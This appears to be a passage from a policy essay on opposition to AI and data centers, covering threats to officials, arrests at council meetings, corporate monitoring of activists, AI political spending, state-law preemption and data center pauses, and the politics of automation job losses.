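Executives of large technology companies had expensive protection even before the attack on Sam Altman's home. In 2024, Meta spent about $27 million on security for its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, enough to give 2,700 local officials $10,000 each for home security. Local officials rarely have such protection, although the Indianapolis shooting and the threats in Michigan show that they need it.

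Officials should be protected whether or not a data center or an AI model is a good idea, because nobody should have to risk being shot for casting a vote. Threats can also leave residents with fewer ways to influence decisions. Residents could have questioned, lobbied or voted out the Michigan treasurer who resigned after death threats.

Lubrano recommends protecting people after carefully assessing the threat, and making power grids and other infrastructure more resilient so that one failure doesn't cut off a whole district. A backup power line is especially good protection because it makes sabotage less harmful without restricting protest. Lubrano also warns that ignoring, condemning or repressing lawful critics could deepen their grievances and support extremists' claim that peaceful methods don't work.

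Police can sometimes act against a suspected attacker without treating everyone connected to him as a threat. Shortly before the April attacks in the United States, police in Rome detained a man who was allegedly planning attacks inspired by Ted Kaczynski. Lubrano reports that he allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers. If the allegations are true, the police had good reason to detain him, but following his page is not evidence that someone plans violence.

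Arrests at American public meetings are harder to justify as protection. *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least 37 arrests connected with data center protests between January and early August. Police intervened in another 12 cases. One of those arrested was Pablo Payan, a maintenance manager who wanted to speak about an Amazon data center at a meeting in Hobart, Indiana. He refused to identify himself for the record, and police began to remove him. Payan says they arrested him when he asked why. The charges were criminal trespass and disorderly conduct.

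A council can reasonably ask speakers for their names and remove people who stop others from speaking. There have also been few arrests for a country with more than 800 groups opposing data centers. But Wilkins writes that the people arrested all felt elected officials were deferring to technology companies instead of their constituents. An arrest for a minor breach of the rules will probably strengthen that belief, including among people who only see the video. Checking bags at the door would do more to protect the council, and everyone could still speak.

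Companies also look for threats themselves. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, September 2026) reported that Anthropic listed activism as a "global threat" and was building a system to monitor activists. Anthropic has good reason to look for threats, since the man accused of attacking Altman's home allegedly carried a list of AI executives' addresses. Its system could be easy to defend if it searches public posts for threats of violence, but much harder if it keeps files on people for organizing demonstrations.

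Even accurate software for predicting violence would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 angry critics, five of whom will attack someone. If the software detects four of the five and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms and four correct ones. A trained person could check each alarm, which might be worthwhile if it saved a life. But if the company passed all the names to the police, it would cast suspicion on 250 innocent people for every attacker it found. Schuurman and Carthy's comparison of extremists suggests that peaceful activism is also a poor warning sign.

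The builders of Superphénix helped the police because they correctly expected trouble, but their help also supported activists' belief that the state and the company were on the same side. An AI company can reduce this risk by monitoring only for violence, publishing its rules, deleting records of people who pose no threat and letting an outsider check that it does so.

### Money, state laws and pauses

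AI companies and investors are also spending heavily on politics. Leading the Future, the fund whose backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favors candidates who want a single national set of AI rules. The first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. But the industry is divided. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

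Campaign spending restricts opposition less directly than a ban on petitions would. Voters can ignore the advertisements, and many seem willing to when the question is a data center in their own town. But a legislator who sees $10 million spent against a colleague may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and voters won't know they lost the chance to support it.

Overriding state AI laws would take away one way for opponents to influence policy. Companies can reasonably argue that complying with 50 different sets of rules is expensive, particularly for small firms. But if Congress blocks state laws without passing strong national ones, people who have persuaded their own legislature lose the protections they won. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge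 some state AI laws in court. The order also called for a national law that would leave most state rules on data centers in place. Under such a law, opponents of data centers could still seek state rules, but people worried about jobs or dangerous models might not be able to.

State governments can also respond by delaying projects. In early 2026 legislators in New York, Georgia and several other states proposed statewide pauses on data centers, and the New York bill called for at least three years without new permits. Like the Dutch delays over nuclear power, a pause gives people time to argue before construction makes the decision hard to reverse. It also imposes costs on developers and on towns that want the tax revenue. If officials have already decided to approve the projects and are only waiting for opponents to tire, a pause could leave opponents more distrustful than an immediate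 decision would.

### Who speaks for people who lose work?

Political parties have been slow to address the losses from automation. Battiston and colleagues found that neither AI nor automation featured prominently in parties' platforms or social media posts in Europe or the United States. Yet most people in the comparison group of their late 2024 survey wanted politicians to intervene, and 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

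Politicians may have little to gain from raising the subject of AI's effects on jobs. In a study by Battiston and colleagues, invented political statements tended to bring opinions closer together, because people changed their views most when a statement contradicted what they already believed. A party looking for an issue that will excite its own supporters may therefore choose another one. The effects of AI are also uncertain, so a party that promises to protect one occupation may find a few years later that another needed help more. Research by Borwein and colleagues, cited by Battiston and colleagues, suggests that voters are less drawn to candidates who promise protection from automation than to those who promise protection from jobs moving abroad.

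Even when parties neglect their concerns, displaced workers can still form groups, lobby and run for office, and Sanders's bill shows that at least one prominent politician wants to represent them. The survey also took place before the data center fights of 2026, which may have made parties pay more attention to AI. But those fights gave voters something specific to decide, since residents of many towns can vote on a data center or on the councilors who approved it. A copywriter who loses work to a chatbot, by contrast, may find that no candidate on the ballot has a plan to help.
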